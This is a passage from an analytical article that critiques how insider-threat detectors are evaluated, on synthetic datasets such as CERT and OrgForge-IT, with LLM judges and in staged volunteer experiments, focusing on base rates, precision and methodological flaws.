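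Even the lower scores overstate the detectors' performance, because so many of the test cases were malicious. When Yu and colleagues trained three of the detectors on CERT data and tested them on Chimera, all three flagged every case and had a precision of 0.30. The precision of a detector that flags everything equals the share of cases that are malicious, so that share was about 30%. If it was also 30% when DS-IID scored 0.823 on the game studio, DS-IID had a false positive rate of about 15%. In the previous section's company, where 80 of 100,000 user-days are malicious, that rate would produce more than 15,000 false alarms and a precision of 0.5%. The reported accuracy figures suggest that the share was higher than 30%, which would make the false positive rate even higher.

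The detectors also often performed poorly when trained on one simulated organisation and tested on another. A support vector machine trained on the medical institution had an F1 of 0.25 at the game studio, where flagging everyone would score 0.46. DS-IID did much better, scoring between 0.74 and 0.80 whenever it was trained on one Chimera organisation and tested on another, but it fell to about 0.47 when it was trained on CERT. If detectors perform poorly when the simulator changes, their scores on a single synthetic company are weak evidence of how well they would work at a real one.

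### OrgForge-IT's fixed facts

When language models write the records of a synthetic company, those records can contradict each other. One model might write a chat in which a server fails at 3 a.m., while another writes a repair ticket that puts the failure at 9 a.m., and a detector could mistake the discrepancy for a cover-up. *OrgForge-IT* prevents this by keeping all the facts in an ordinary program, which determines what happens, when and to whom. Language models only write the text of messages and documents, and they cannot change the facts. The program stores the correct labels in a separate file that the detectors never receive.

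The dataset covers 51 days and contains 2,904 records, of which 106 (3.6%) belong to threats. There are three threat subjects:

- Jordan is careless and leaves a password or similar secret in a description of some code.
- Tasha is disgruntled, writes passive-aggressive messages, logs on at odd hours and reads other departments' tickets.
- Jax is malicious. Over several days, Jax copies files in bulk, compresses them and moves them to a cloud folder or removable drive. Jax also phones a colleague, Chris, and then logs in to Chris's account.

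Ten language models acted as detectors. Each read the records one week at a time, escalated anyone with at least two warning signs, then studied that person's full records and gave a verdict. The main scores cover only Tasha and Jax, because Jordan's one mistake cannot produce two signs. A separate scan looks for exposed passwords. The false positive rate in the table comes from a check on 48 innocent employees during a period before any threats began.

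| Models | F1 of final verdicts | False positive rate before the threats |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral 2, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, Mistral Large, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.80 | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.80 | 2.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.80 | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 81.3% |

At the same F1 of 0.80, the number of innocent people flagged ranged from 1 to 39. The paper calls this gap two orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 39.

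Chris accounts for the difference between 0.80 and 1.00. All ten models identified Tasha and Jax, but eight also judged Chris to be suspicious or a likely threat. The login to Chris's account came from an unfamiliar Mac at a home address while Chris was working normally on his usual devices. Devstral and Opus treated the two sessions as evidence that someone else was using the account. Sonnet's answer mentioned Chris's normal logins that day but still called him suspicious. This matters because a company that made the same mistake would investigate the victim. However, the difference involves only one invented person and concerns who used an account rather than what anyone intended.

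The records also contain fields that make the task easier. Some logins have a field that marks the device as new or the network address as anomalous. Another field links the last step of Jax's theft to the day it began. Every suspicious login that the program plants has a field indicating that no related activity is expected. In a real company, someone would have to work out this information before a model could read it. Stronger models have come out since this test in March 2026, but two of the ten models tested already gave perfect verdicts, so the dataset can't show how much better the new ones are.

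### Logs from a language model

*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* uses the same language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to help create the logs and to judge them. According to the abstract, Sonnet synthesised the messages. But in the paper's description of the method, language models only drafted the code for the program that generated the messages, and the researchers checked and debugged that code.

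The main dataset has 385 log lines, including four threats. Sonnet and GPT-4o, both now old models, each processed it three times. Besides finding all four threats, Sonnet raised between 35 and 42 false alarms per run, and GPT-4o between 165 and 174. On a second set of 385 lines with no threats, Sonnet flagged 45 and GPT-4o flagged 177. Both models flagged ordinary lines at about the same rate whether or not the dataset contained threats.

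Sonnet was clearly less prone to false alarms here, but the study can't show why. Sonnet may be better at judging logs, or it may have had an advantage because these logs came from code drafted by language models, perhaps including Sonnet. Comparing the two models on logs from an unrelated source would help distinguish these explanations.

The study also reports AUCs of 0.994 for Sonnet and 0.960 for GPT-4o, which should be disregarded. According to the paper, each line's score was the model's confidence if the line was truly a threat and 1 minus that confidence if it was not, so the ranking was built using the correct answers. A model that was 90% confident in every verdict, right or wrong, would get a perfect AUC.

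The task is narrow. The lines do not form sequences of related events, and the models received them in batches of 32, so there was little behaviour over time to interpret. In one threat, a user runs a command that tries to open a system shell through an unapproved application. A model can classify this command as dangerous without any information about the user, but it cannot distinguish a saboteur from an administrator testing the company's defences.

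### Whether realism can reveal intent

Language models have greatly improved the text of simulated companies, but it is probably still not equivalent to human writing. Gelman and Hastings (2025), in *Scalable and Ethical Insider Threat Detection through Data Synthesis and Analysis*, tested how well language models detect threatening sentiment. The models did worse on human text than on synthetic text, and the synthetic text was somewhat less varied. A detector tested only on synthetic messages may therefore look better than it is.

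More realistic simulations could also, in principle, help researchers infer intent. Chimera's attacks come from documented cases, but its agents decide many of the details. An agent instructed to steal source code might neglect its other work or start avoiding a colleague, even though nobody scripted either behaviour. If real thieves do the same, researchers could discover a warning sign in the simulation and then look for it in real logs.

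Only real logs can show whether the sign is useful. A simulated thief steals because it was instructed to, and has no career to lose and no grievance. Its side effects may come from the language model rather than from the theft, like the late nights of DeepSeek's simulated employees. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to design the attack workflows. So this kind of simulation can suggest hypotheses about malicious people, but it can't test them.

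Better text does not remove the problem with Nadia Bell's uploads either. Suppose a language model writes all of Bell's emails, and one mentions her manager's permission. A detector that reads the email can clear her, which is an improvement on counting uploads. But whoever builds the dataset still has to decide how often thieves write such emails as cover and how often honest employees forget to write them. In *OrgForge-IT*, disgruntled employees write passive-aggressive messages, while malicious ones write deliberately neutral messages to hide their feelings. A detector that learned this rule perfectly would have learned the dataset designer's theory of how malicious people write.

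A detector that can't find a planted theft among believable simulated emails and meetings, or that flags everyone when the simulator changes, is unlikely to do well in a real office. Success in a realistic simulation is weaker evidence, because a real thief may not behave like the simulated one.

Glasser and Lindauer proposed taking the innocent background from real data and the malicious activity from technical logs of real insiders. They considered such logs "rare or non-existent", and neither Chimera nor *OrgForge-IT* uses any. Real background data is easier to obtain if a company is willing to share it. In *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues inserted red-team activity into such data, so only the malicious activity was invented.

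## Detection rates reported on the CERT data

Insider threat detectors are tested mainly on CERT's simulated companies, and the published scores are high. Elbasheer and Akinfaderin list twelve earlier detectors for comparison, ten of which have a recall above 90%. But the list gives a false positive rate for only five, so readers can't tell from it how many innocent people the other seven flagged.

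*The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviewed 131 studies from 2013 to 2025 that applied machine learning to the CERT data. Nearly half used release 4.2, and under a quarter used release 6.2, which has a much more realistic share of insiders. The studies differed in how they divided data between training and testing, and in how they decided how many innocent cases to keep. Few reported how many alerts an analyst must review to find an insider, or how long detection takes. Jurišić and Tomičić conclude that it is nearly impossible to tell which method is best, and that the popularity of release 4.2 has created a "performance bubble".

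The review counts methods and releases but doesn't tabulate scores, so it can't show how inflated the reported scores are. Simple arithmetic and a closer look at individual papers give a better idea.

### Why the release matters

The detector in the previous section's example had a false positive rate of 5%, and its precision was far lower on release 6.2 than on release 4.2. Its precision would still be lower on release 6.2 if the false positive rate fell to 1% and recall stayed at 90%.

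| | Release 4.2 | Release 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious employees flagged | 63 of 70 | 4.5 of 5 (on average) |
| Innocent employees flagged | 9 of 930 | 40 of 3,995 |
| Precision | 87% | 10% |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.18 |

The detector is equally good in both columns. Its F1 is five times higher on release 4.2 only because insiders are 56 times as common there.

Le and Zincir-Heywood ran the same detectors on both releases, and most of them ranked malicious days higher in release 6.2, which suggests that the insiders there are not better hidden. The table shows results for their autoencoder, which compared each day with the same user's previous 30 days. The precision figures are calculated from their counts of malicious days, 966 in release 4.2 and 35 in release 6.2.

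| Investigation budget | Recall, 4.2 | Recall, 6.2 | Precision, 4.2 | Precision, 6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of user-days | 12% | 43% | 3.5% | 0.11% |
| 5% | 36% | 81% | 2.1% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 62% | 96% | 1.8% | 0.02% |

The autoencoder found a larger share of the malicious days in release 6.2 than in release 4.2 at every budget, but an analyst would have to read at least 30 times as many alerts for each one found. Part of the difference in recall probably comes from the mix of scenarios. In release 4.2, 861 of the 966 malicious days belong to employees who look for a new job and copy data before they leave, a kind of theft that looks a lot like ordinary work.

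### Finding five insiders on a budget

Le and Zincir-Heywood's 2021 study is still unusually informative because it used all 4,000 employees in release 6.2 and counted people as well as days. The study trained its detectors without labels on data from 200 randomly chosen employees, covering the first half of the period. When the autoencoder scored whole weeks, reviewing the highest-scoring 0.1% was enough to find three of the five insiders. That is about 283 user-weeks over the whole dataset, or roughly four a week.

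The other two insiders were much harder to find. This table shows how many innocent people the autoencoder had flagged by the time its threshold was low enough to catch each insider. This version of the autoencoder compared each week with the previous 60 days.

| Insider | Innocent people flagged | Share of innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator who installs a keylogger | 2 | 0.04% |
| Employee who uploads data to WikiLeaks | 5 | 0.12% |
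| Employee who searches a colleague's computer | 6 | 0.15% |
| Job seeker who copies data to a removable drive | 519 | 13.00% |
| Employee who uploads documents to Dropbox | 1,057 | 26.46% |

A single recall figure does not show this split. Three of the insiders do things that hardly anyone else in the simulation does, while the other two mostly do more of what their colleagues do. In this breakdown, the autoencoder missed the Dropbox user until it was flagging 8.36% of innocent weeks, although according to the abstract a budget under 5% is enough to find every insider.

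Le and Zincir-Heywood also report detection delay, which most studies leave out. With daily data, the autoencoder caught each insider within about three days of the first malicious act. But they measured this with a 10% budget, or around 280 alerts a day on release 6.2.

### Checking higher scores

Elbasheer and Akinfaderin report an accuracy of 96.61% for their transformer. The test covered 384 people from releases 4.2, 5.2 and 6.2, none of them used in training, and 174 of them (45%) were malicious. The transformer caught 173 of the 174 and flagged 12 of the 210 innocent people.

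They also tested it on release 6.2 alone, with all five insiders but only 120 of the 3,995 innocent employees. It caught all five and flagged seven innocent people, for a precision of 42% and an F1 of 0.59. If it flagged innocent people at the same rate across the whole release, it would produce about 233 false alarms, for a precision of 2%. Its accuracy would be about 94%, below the 99.9% a program would get by flagging nobody.

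The paper's discussion also misstates the false positive rate as 0.0571%. Twelve out of 210 is 0.0571 as a proportion, or 5.71%. At the correct rate, there would be 228 false alarms among the innocent employees of release 6.2, rather than two.

INSIGHT-LLM, Song and Zheng's system that combines text, tone, sequence and relationships, classifies single activities such as one email or one file access. They trained it on activity from 2010 and tested it on the first half of 2011, which is a sensible split because a real detector can't learn from the future. On release 4.2, they report a precision of 0.963, a recall of 0.968, a false positive rate of 4.8% and an F1 of 0.971.

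These numbers can't all be right, because F1 always lies between precision and recall, and here it is higher than both. The precision of 0.963 is a bigger problem. Song and Zheng count 4,478 innocent activities for every malicious one in release 4.2. If the test months are similar, a false positive rate of 4.8% would produce about 213 false alarms for each malicious activity, and precision would be about 0.5%. A precision of 0.963 would require more malicious activities than innocent ones in the test data. The scores may come from a balanced sample, but the paper doesn't describe one.

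The highest score on release 6.2 may be an F1 of 0.8941, from a language model that Song and colleagues fine-tuned in 2025. *OrgForge-IT* calls this the strongest result known to its authors. The model first learned general patterns of behaviour and then used data about each user to separate harmless oddities from threats.

This score can't come from a single count of people. With five insiders, the nearest possible F1 values are 0.889 (four caught and no false alarms) and 0.909 (five caught and one false alarm). So it must either be based on a smaller unit, such as days, or be an average of several runs. If it is based on days across the whole release, and precision and recall are about equal, the model raised about four false alarms in 1.39 million innocent days. That would be extraordinary, so it seems more likely that the test used a much smaller sample.

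Some recent results are lower. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* reports a precision of 0.576 and a recall of 0.814 on release 4.2 data, scored by person. In the same comparison, a detector based on a general-purpose text encoder raised fewer than one false alarm a day but found almost no insiders, with an F1 of 0.031.

### What inflates the scores

**Resampling before the split.** Malicious examples are so rare that a classifier can do well in training by calling everyone innocent. To prevent this, researchers often add copies of the malicious examples, or create artificial ones. A popular method called SMOTE picks a point between two similar malicious examples:

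new example = a + λ(b − a), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1

If an insider copied 40 files on one day and 60 on another, SMOTE might create an artificial day with 50. This is fine as long as SMOTE uses only the training data. But if researchers create the artificial day before splitting the data, the day with 60 files may end up in the test set while the artificial day based on it is in the training set. The classifier is then trained partly on information from the test set.

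In *Classifier Suites for Insider Threat Detection*, Noever (2019) turned release 4.2 into 18,000 user-months in five classes: innocent, departed, thief, leaker and saboteur. Noever oversampled the rare classes to produce a balanced set of 78,446 cases, then used cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were over 98% accurate.

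Noever's other balanced set, made by discarding cases instead of adding them, has ten cases per class, so the smallest class seems to have had only about ten real cases. If oversampling copied those ten, each appeared about 1,570 times, and nearly every saboteur in the test had an exact copy in the training data. Copying may not explain the whole score, since random forests were also 94% accurate on the set of 50 cases. But that test was tiny, and its classes were just as unrealistically balanced.

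Noever also ranked the original 18,000 user-months by each of six warning signs. Depending on the sign, 84% to 100% of the top 100 were false alarms. Noever takes this as evidence against simple rules, but did not test the random forests in the same way.

*MambaITD* (2025), which tests a newer type of sequence model on releases 4.2 and 5.2, avoids this mistake by splitting the data first and applying SMOTE only to the training set.

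An easier test can raise a detector's score. Le and Zincir-Heywood describe a rival detector that reached an AUC of 0.999 on release 6.2, in a test with 500 users and only one insider, the WikiLeaks uploader. Their own method scored 0.9996 when they counted only that insider and about 0.98 when they counted all five. Another rival detector's test included only 12 innocent users.

Yumlembam and colleagues limited release 6.2 to the months around the insiders' activity, which removes many innocent days that could produce false alarms. They trained on 70% of the data and tested on the other 30%. Because they had cut sessions into short pieces, parts of the same theft may be in both the training and test sets, unless the split kept them together.

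Testing a detector on the same employees it was trained on isn't always a mistake, because a real company has each employee's past records and a detector needs them for a baseline. But a classifier trained on labelled insiders may learn to recognise the people instead of the thefts. *MambaITD* divides its data by daily sessions, so the same employee can appear in both the training and test sets.

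Beadles and Cain trained their autoencoder on ordinary periods from before and after each attack by the 99 insiders in release 5.2. They tested it on other periods from the same people. This can show whether an attack stands out from the rest of an insider's record. But a company would not know whose records to choose, and it would not yet have the records from after the attack.

How much this overlap inflates scores on CERT is still mostly suspected rather than measured. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) offers a measurement from a neighbouring field, the detection of attacks on internet-connected devices. It compares a random split with one that keeps each recording of network traffic entirely in either the training set or the test set. With one set of features, the random split raised recall from 79.65% to 93.65%, but it also produced more false alarms, so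 F1 hardly changed. With another set of features, the random split lowered F1. A leak between training and test data can therefore inflate one measure without inflating another.

*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) shows that an anomaly score on the CERT data can depend on who the person is. The detector is a language model trained on written summaries of innocent employees' days. Its score measures how badly it predicts a new summary, which includes a profile of the employee's job and personality as well as the day's activity.

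| Part of the summary that counts towards the score | AUC, all employees' days together | AUC, each insider's days compared only with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Profile only | 0.464 | 0.523 |
| Activity only | 0.843 | 0.851 |

The usual AUC compares malicious days with everyone's normal days, and 99.53% of the pairs in this test involved two different people. It therefore barely measures whether a detector can tell a given insider's malicious days from their normal ones. Here the profile made the results worse, so information about identity doesn't always inflate a score. But Angdembay also looked inside the model for patterns that were more active on malicious days, and one of the five strongest got 83% of its activity from just one of the 35 insiders used to find them. An analyst could mistake a pattern like this for a general sign of theft.

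Recall counted by day can mislead when the task is to find people. In release 4.2, the job seekers are 30 of the 70 insiders but account for 89% of the malicious days. A detector that caught the other 40 insiders on every malicious day but missed all the job seekers would have a recall of 57% by person and 11% by day.

Counting by person instead of by week raises the false positive rate. Le and Zincir-Heywood's autoencoder flagged 8.36% of innocent weeks but 26.46% of innocent people, because one flagged week is enough to flag a person. A study could therefore make a detector look better by reporting recall by person and false positives by day. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* reports precision both by user-day and by person. No version of the framework exceeded 0.225 by user-day, but the full version reached 0.576 by person.

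On release 4.2, a program that flags nobody is 93% accurate when scored by person and 99.7% accurate when scored by day. Jurišić and Tomičić find that most studies now use F1 or AUC instead of accuracy. This helps, but F1 still depends heavily on how many innocent cases the researchers keep in the test.

Individual papers document all of these problems, or report numbers that directly imply them, except for the effect of having the same people in the training and test data. It is less clear how common the problems are. Jurišić and Tomičić found that the splits were inconsistent, but didn't count how many of the 131 studies resampled too early or tested on people from the training data.

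### The case for a shared benchmark

Many of these mistakes are visible only because the data are public. Anyone can count the insiders in release 6.2 and work out that an F1 of 0.8941 is inconsistent with having only five people to detect. If a company reported the same score on its own private logs, outsiders couldn't check it.

Shared data also let researchers compare methods fairly, even if the absolute detection rates mean little outside the simulation. Le and Zincir-Heywood tested four detectors with several ways of representing the same days, and repeated each test ten times. Replacing raw counts with percentiles relative to the user's recent past raised the autoencoder's AUC from 0.854 to 0.902 on release 4.2, and from 0.952 to 0.974 on release 6.2.

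Using percentiles instead of raw counts helped much more when the autoencoder was trained on one simulated company and tested on the other. A model trained on release 4.2 had an AUC by person of 0.908 on release 6.2 with percentiles, but only 0.511 with raw counts, which is barely better than chance. This difference matters to any company that buys a detector trained on another company's employees.

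They also tested the detectors with malicious insiders in the training data, which a real company can't rule out. The autoencoder still did better than the other three detectors with up to 30 insiders among 200 training users. This experiment requires a dataset that identifies the insiders.

Papers disagree on how many days in the CERT data are malicious. Le and Zincir-Heywood count 966 in release 4.2 and 35 in release 6.2. Angdembay, after correcting the published incident calendars, counts 1,362 and 73. Angdembay labels every day in an insider's incident calendar as malicious, though some of the actions on those days may be innocent. Recall by day can therefore differ between two papers that use the same release and the same detector.

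Jurišić and Tomičić recommend testing with realistically few insiders and checking results across releases. Release 6.2 alone isn't enough, because its five insiders are too few to measure recall well. It would be better to measure recall separately for each scenario on release 4.2, measure false alarms on all 3,995 innocent employees in release 6.2 with the same detector and threshold, and calculate precision for a range of plausible base rates. This would still test only three of the five scenarios, but the results would be much easier to compare.

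## Experiments with volunteers given malicious goals

Experiments with volunteers are useful because logs of real thefts rarely become public and simulated thieves follow a script. The experimenter tells some volunteers to steal, gives others an innocent reason to do similar work, and compares the two groups' logs. The experimenter assigns the intent, so it doesn't have to be inferred. If the roles are assigned at random, the groups should otherwise be alike on average.

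This design can measure how often people with a malicious purpose do a given thing, which is the half of the likelihood ratio that company logs lack. Researchers can also compare these people with innocent people who have a good reason to do something unusual, such as Helen Marsh on the evening before a customer visit.

### ELICIT and its missing comparison group

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, adopted this design after building a detector called ELICIT. Maloof and Stephens (2007) built it to find insiders who stay within their permissions but collect information unrelated to their duties. They converted 284 days of traffic from a corporate network with about 3,900 users into 91 million events, such as searches, downloads and print jobs.

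ELICIT has 76 detectors. One issues an alert when somebody searches for any of 13 sensitive words, such as "proprietary". Another issues an alert when somebody prints on a different floor from their office, which is rare, since employees sent 95% of their documents to a printer on their own floor. A Bayesian network combines the alerts into a daily score for each person, using probabilities that three experts estimated.

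All the volunteers in the test were members of a red team, who acted out thefts inspired by real cases, including that of Aldrich Ames. An intermediary inserted their activity into the company's records, and the researchers knew only which month to search.

| Staged theft | Days active | Days detected | Daily rank among all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee collects material on aviation | 4 | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
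| Administrator collects financial data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same theft by another team member | 3 | 2 | 341, 1, 1 |
| Departing employee collects sensitive documents | 4 | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| Employee collects documents on knowledge management | 5 | 5 | 2, 1, 2, 1, 20 |
| Employee takes aviation software | 2 | 0 | 149, 238 |

ELICIT detected the thief on 16 of 19 days (84%) and flagged an average of 23 innocent people a day out of 1,548 (1.5%). An analyst who checked only the two highest-ranked people each day would still have caught the thief on 15 of those 16 days.

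Maloof and Stephens detected five of six staged thefts, but they excluded two more because incorrect settings had routed the traffic around their sensors. A company would count those two as misses, which would make the result five out of eight.

A larger problem is that the red team gathered material outside its normal work while everyone else did their usual jobs, so the detectors may have responded to unfamiliar topics and heavy searching rather than to theft. The false alarms also suggest this. Administrative staff, whose work often crosses departmental boundaries, made up 10% of users but 39% of false alarms, which made them nearly six times as likely as other employees to be falsely flagged. An honest employee asked to research aviation for a new project might have ranked as high as the thief did.

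### The same search for two reasons

*Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets* (Caputo, Maloof and Stephens, 2009) explains that the work on ELICIT led MITRE to run an experiment with an innocent comparison group. For *Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness* (2009), Caputo, Stephens and colleagues recruited 61 MITRE employees and randomly assigned them to a malicious or a benign role.

The participants believed they were testing software that blocks keystroke loggers. Researchers can tell people to behave maliciously, but telling a comparison group not to would reveal the purpose of the study. The person running the sessions didn't know the hypotheses either.

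Both roles described someone short of money. Participants in the malicious role had accepted a better-paid job on condition that they brought inside information about a sensitive contract. Those in the benign role were researching a topic for an important team and would be promoted if their work was excellent. Everyone had ten hours over seven days on a monitored laptop and handed in their findings on a CD.

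The malicious participants handed in an average of 375 megabytes, compared with 69 for the benign ones. They tended to run more searches, download whatever they could find and keep whole documents, while the benign participants selected and organised the material. The malicious participants also split the work into more sessions and more often opened search engines' stored copies of pages, which Caputo and colleagues interpreted as attempts to avoid monitoring.

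The scenarios called for different products, although Caputo and colleagues considered them balanced except for intent. A new employer who wants inside information will want the documents, while a team that has commissioned research will want an answer. An honest employee handing a project to a successor might also copy everything, and a spy whose client wanted a two-page summary might copy very little. The difference in megabytes may therefore reflect what the recipient needed.

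The averages also don't show how much the groups overlapped. A few participants who copied very large amounts could have raised the malicious average even if most of the others copied about as much as the benign group. The report gives no recall or false positive rate, and the article on trade secrets calls the results preliminary.

A later experiment came closer to isolating intent. MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) reports that in 2021, 150 employees searched for sensitive information on a live corporate network, collected it and sent it outside. Benign participants sent it to a government customer as part of their job, and malicious participants sent it to a competitor. A third group also had the malicious role, but its members had deep expertise in cyber attack and defence. Sensors recorded everyone during the week of the task and the weeks before and after,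 so the analysts could also compare each participant's behaviour during the task with their ordinary work.

MITRE reports many indicators of malicious searching and collecting, but says that anomaly detection was "not helpful". This seems to contradict ELICIT, which relied heavily on detectors of unusual activity. The most likely explanation is that the innocent participants in 2021 were also gathering material they didn't normally use and sending it out of the company, so a good anomaly detector should have flagged both groups. MITRE's summary gives no detection rates, so we can't tell how badly anomaly detection failed or how well the new indicators did.

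MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) combines these data with those from a 2018 experiment in which 150 on-site employees searched for and collected information but did not send any out. Malicious participants used different search strategies from benign ones, and most of the indicators worked for both remote and on-site staff. Sending data out often left traces in the logs, but these were hard to distinguish from innocent activity. MITRE therefore recommends concentrating on what people do before they send data out.

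MITRE also advises against treating work outside normal hours as a warning sign unless it is extreme. This conflicts with the synthetic datasets, in which late work is part of CERT's WikiLeaks scenario and *OrgForge-IT*'s malicious characters often log on at night. However, volunteers carrying out an assigned task had little reason to wait until the office was empty, and in 2021 they were all working from home.

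The same analysis tested whether the order of actions helps detection. MITRE generated 5,957,005 short sequences from about 8,000 activities it had already identified as possible indicators, and found only 13 that looked useful. Some of those may be flukes, because even a test that passed only one useless sequence in a million would let through about six. This is strong evidence against looking for fixed lists of steps, but weaker evidence against LSTMs and transformers, which can recognise a pattern even when other actions interrupt it.

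MITRE's *Malicious Insiders’ Information Search and Collection Indicators from UAM* describes its indicators as ready for evaluation in working insider-threat programmes. Such an evaluation could measure how many innocent employees show them in a normal month, which an experiment with assigned tasks can't measure.

### A colleague's unlocked computer

In *Modeling User Search Behavior for Masquerade Detection*, Ben Salem and Stolfo of Columbia University used a much shorter task to study masqueraders. They randomly assigned 60 computer science students to three roles. In each role, a colleague had gone to lunch and left a computer unlocked for 15 minutes. The computer held more than 100,000 files, at least 80 of which contained personal information that a thief could use.

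| Role | Situation | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Short of money and resentful of the colleague's promotion, and told to find anything of financial value | Opened many files and explored many folders |
| Benign | Own hard drive has failed, and an urgent team project is due | Did little exploring |
| Neutral | No particular reason to use the computer | Mostly left it alone, though some explored out of curiosity |

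The malicious group did not use automated search tools more than the others. Ben Salem and Stolfo attribute this to a penalty for being discovered, which led most of that group to browse folders by hand. The neutral group is useful because some of its students also explored out of curiosity, though nobody had told them to steal.

Ben Salem and Stolfo then built a detector, but they did not use it to test the difference between these roles. They recorded 18 other students on their own computers for about four days each and trained a one-class support vector machine on each student's normal searching and file use. The detector flagged every two-minute period of malicious activity and 1.1% of the periods of the students' own use. A version based on which programs were running flagged 90.2% of the malicious periods and 42.1% of the students' own.

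The 1.1% false-alarm rate is weak evidence of how the detector would treat honest people using a colleague's computer, because the calculation left out the benign role-players. The detector may have recognised unfamiliarity with the computer, which the malicious and benign role-players shared. At that rate, an employee working continuously for eight hours, or 240 two-minute periods, would set off two or three false alarms a day. Some employees would set off more than others. The detector separated the two kinds of activity perfectly for 12 of the 18 students, but for two students with little data it could catch every malicious period only by flagging 11% to 15% of innocent ones.

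The same experiment also tested decoys. In *On the Design and Execution of Cyber-Security User Studies*, Ben Salem and Stolfo report placing 30 decoy files on the computer. Malicious participants opened far more of them than benign or neutral participants did. Of 40 masqueraders, 17 triggered detection within one minute, another ten within two minutes, and all 40 within ten minutes. This test is more informative than one with attackers alone because it also shows how innocent people behave around decoys. But these masqueraders, like the intruders in the earlier honeypot test, did not know the files.

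Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Eye Tracking Metrics for Insider Threat Detection in a Simulated Work Environment*, tested the "active indicators" of IARPA's SCITE programme in a simulation of financial investigation. These stimuli concerned access to a locked file, which participants in the insider role opened illicitly. Their eye movements suggested that they were under stress and hiding their interest in the file. An innocent person who fears a false accusation might react similarly, and few employers could track their staff's eyes.

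### Games and competitions

Researchers can give participants malicious goals through a written role, or they can use a game that rewards malicious behaviour and leaves the details to the players. *TWOS* (2017) describes a contest between simulated companies in which six teams of four students competed for five days. The rules rewarded both normal and malicious behaviour, with separate sessions for masqueraders and for "traitors", who misuse their own access. Software recorded the players' mouse movements, typing, files, network traffic, emails and logons.

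The contest produced 320 hours of activity, including 18 hours of masquerading and at least two cases of betrayal. The students also tried tactics such as knocking other teams' services offline, so competition can bring out behaviour well beyond a single script. But two traitors are far too few to measure recall, because a detector that caught both could still have a true recall as low as 16%, by the same calculation as for CERT's five insiders. Harilal, Toffalini and colleagues (2018), in *The Wolf of SUTD (TWOS)*, suggest other uses for the data, including checking whether a text's supposed author wrote it.

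In *Behavioral Analysis of Insider Threat*, Azaria, Richardson and colleagues (2014) studied far more people by using an online game, in which 795 participants recruited through Mechanical Turk played honest or malicious employees. Their BAIT algorithms learn from a small number of labelled players and then extend the labels to others, which suits a company with few confirmed insiders. However, players can choose only among the thefts that the game's designers imagined and programmed. Synthetic data has the same limitation, although in the game people make the choices.

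An ADAMS team at the research company PARC instead looked for real disloyalty in an online game. In *Proactive Insider Threat Detection through Graph Learning and Psychological Context*, Brdiczka, Liu and colleagues (2012) analysed more than 350,000 World of Warcraft characters over six months. Players form guilds, lasting groups that share resources and plan attacks on difficult enemies. The team tried to predict which characters would quit their guilds and when, and also estimated their personalities.

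The players in the PARC study had their own motives, and the data contain many more departures than any company has thefts. But quitting a guild is more like resigning than betrayal, because it is permitted, everyone can see it, and the player usually loses little by it. A player who empties the guild's shared bank before leaving would be a much better parallel. Predicting departures could still help a company decide when to look more closely, but it would not identify which leavers steal. Volunteers in the role-playing experiments do something more like what a malicious insider does, but the experimenters gave them their motives.

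*System for Prediction and Early Detection of Insider Attacks (SPEDIA) Dataset* (2025) loses the main advantage of using volunteers, because people with technical backgrounds carried out the attacks during a 30-day exercise while a program simulated the innocent activity. The dataset also includes events derived from CERT's synthetic data. A detector could score well by distinguishing people from software, without learning anything about malice. The roughly equal numbers of malicious and innocent events also make high precision easy to achieve.

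### How much an assigned motive can reveal

Ben Salem and Stolfo argue that a clear and detailed scenario should be enough to make volunteers act as masqueraders, answering the objection that an innocent student can't convincingly play a thief. They cite Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which many people obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks, as evidence that people will follow orders against their own values.

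Milgram's results suggest that volunteers will carry out the task, but they are much weaker evidence that volunteers will do it as a real thief would. Unlike an employee who steals, the volunteer is obeying an authority rather than defying one, has permission, and loses nothing serious if somebody notices. Caputo and colleagues needed considerable effort and repetition to make participants understand the importance of their roles, although most then seemed fully engaged.

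Low stakes could distort the results in either direction. A real thief might be afraid of getting caught, and so take fewer documents than the volunteers did or wait months for a safer opportunity. A frightened thief might also show signs that a calm volunteer doesn't, such as repeatedly checking whether anyone has noticed. Fifteen minutes at an unfamiliar computer, or even a week on a live network, is too short to show how somebody's behaviour changes as a grievance develops.

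Precision also depends on the share of malicious participants, a separate problem that arithmetic can correct. Suppose a rule flags 80% of malicious volunteers and 20% of benign ones. In an experiment with equal numbers of each, its precision is 80%. If it flagged the same percentages of malicious and benign cases among the 5,068 alerts from the earlier base-rate example, its precision would be about 5%.

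The rule may work less well outside the experiment, because the innocent people a detector flags are not all doing the experiment's benign task. Some are moving to a new laptop or preparing a bid. MITRE's 2021 design could cover these cases by adding more innocent roles, each with its own reason to collect and send files. An indicator that separated thieves from people in all of these roles would be much more convincing than one that separated thieves from a single control group.

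More roles would not help with thieves who already have the information they want. Participants in the MITRE and Columbia experiments had to find the information first, and many of the measured differences were in how they searched. Marsh opens her employer's drawings every week, so she could steal them without searching.

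## Staged insiders hidden in a real company's logs

Experiments with volunteers usually compare a few dozen people who have a malicious goal with a few dozen who don't. A company's analysts have a harder job because they must find one person among thousands of others who all do different work. DARPA's ADAMS programme recreated this problem by adding staged thefts, frauds and sabotage to the records of a real workforce.

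### Casting real employees

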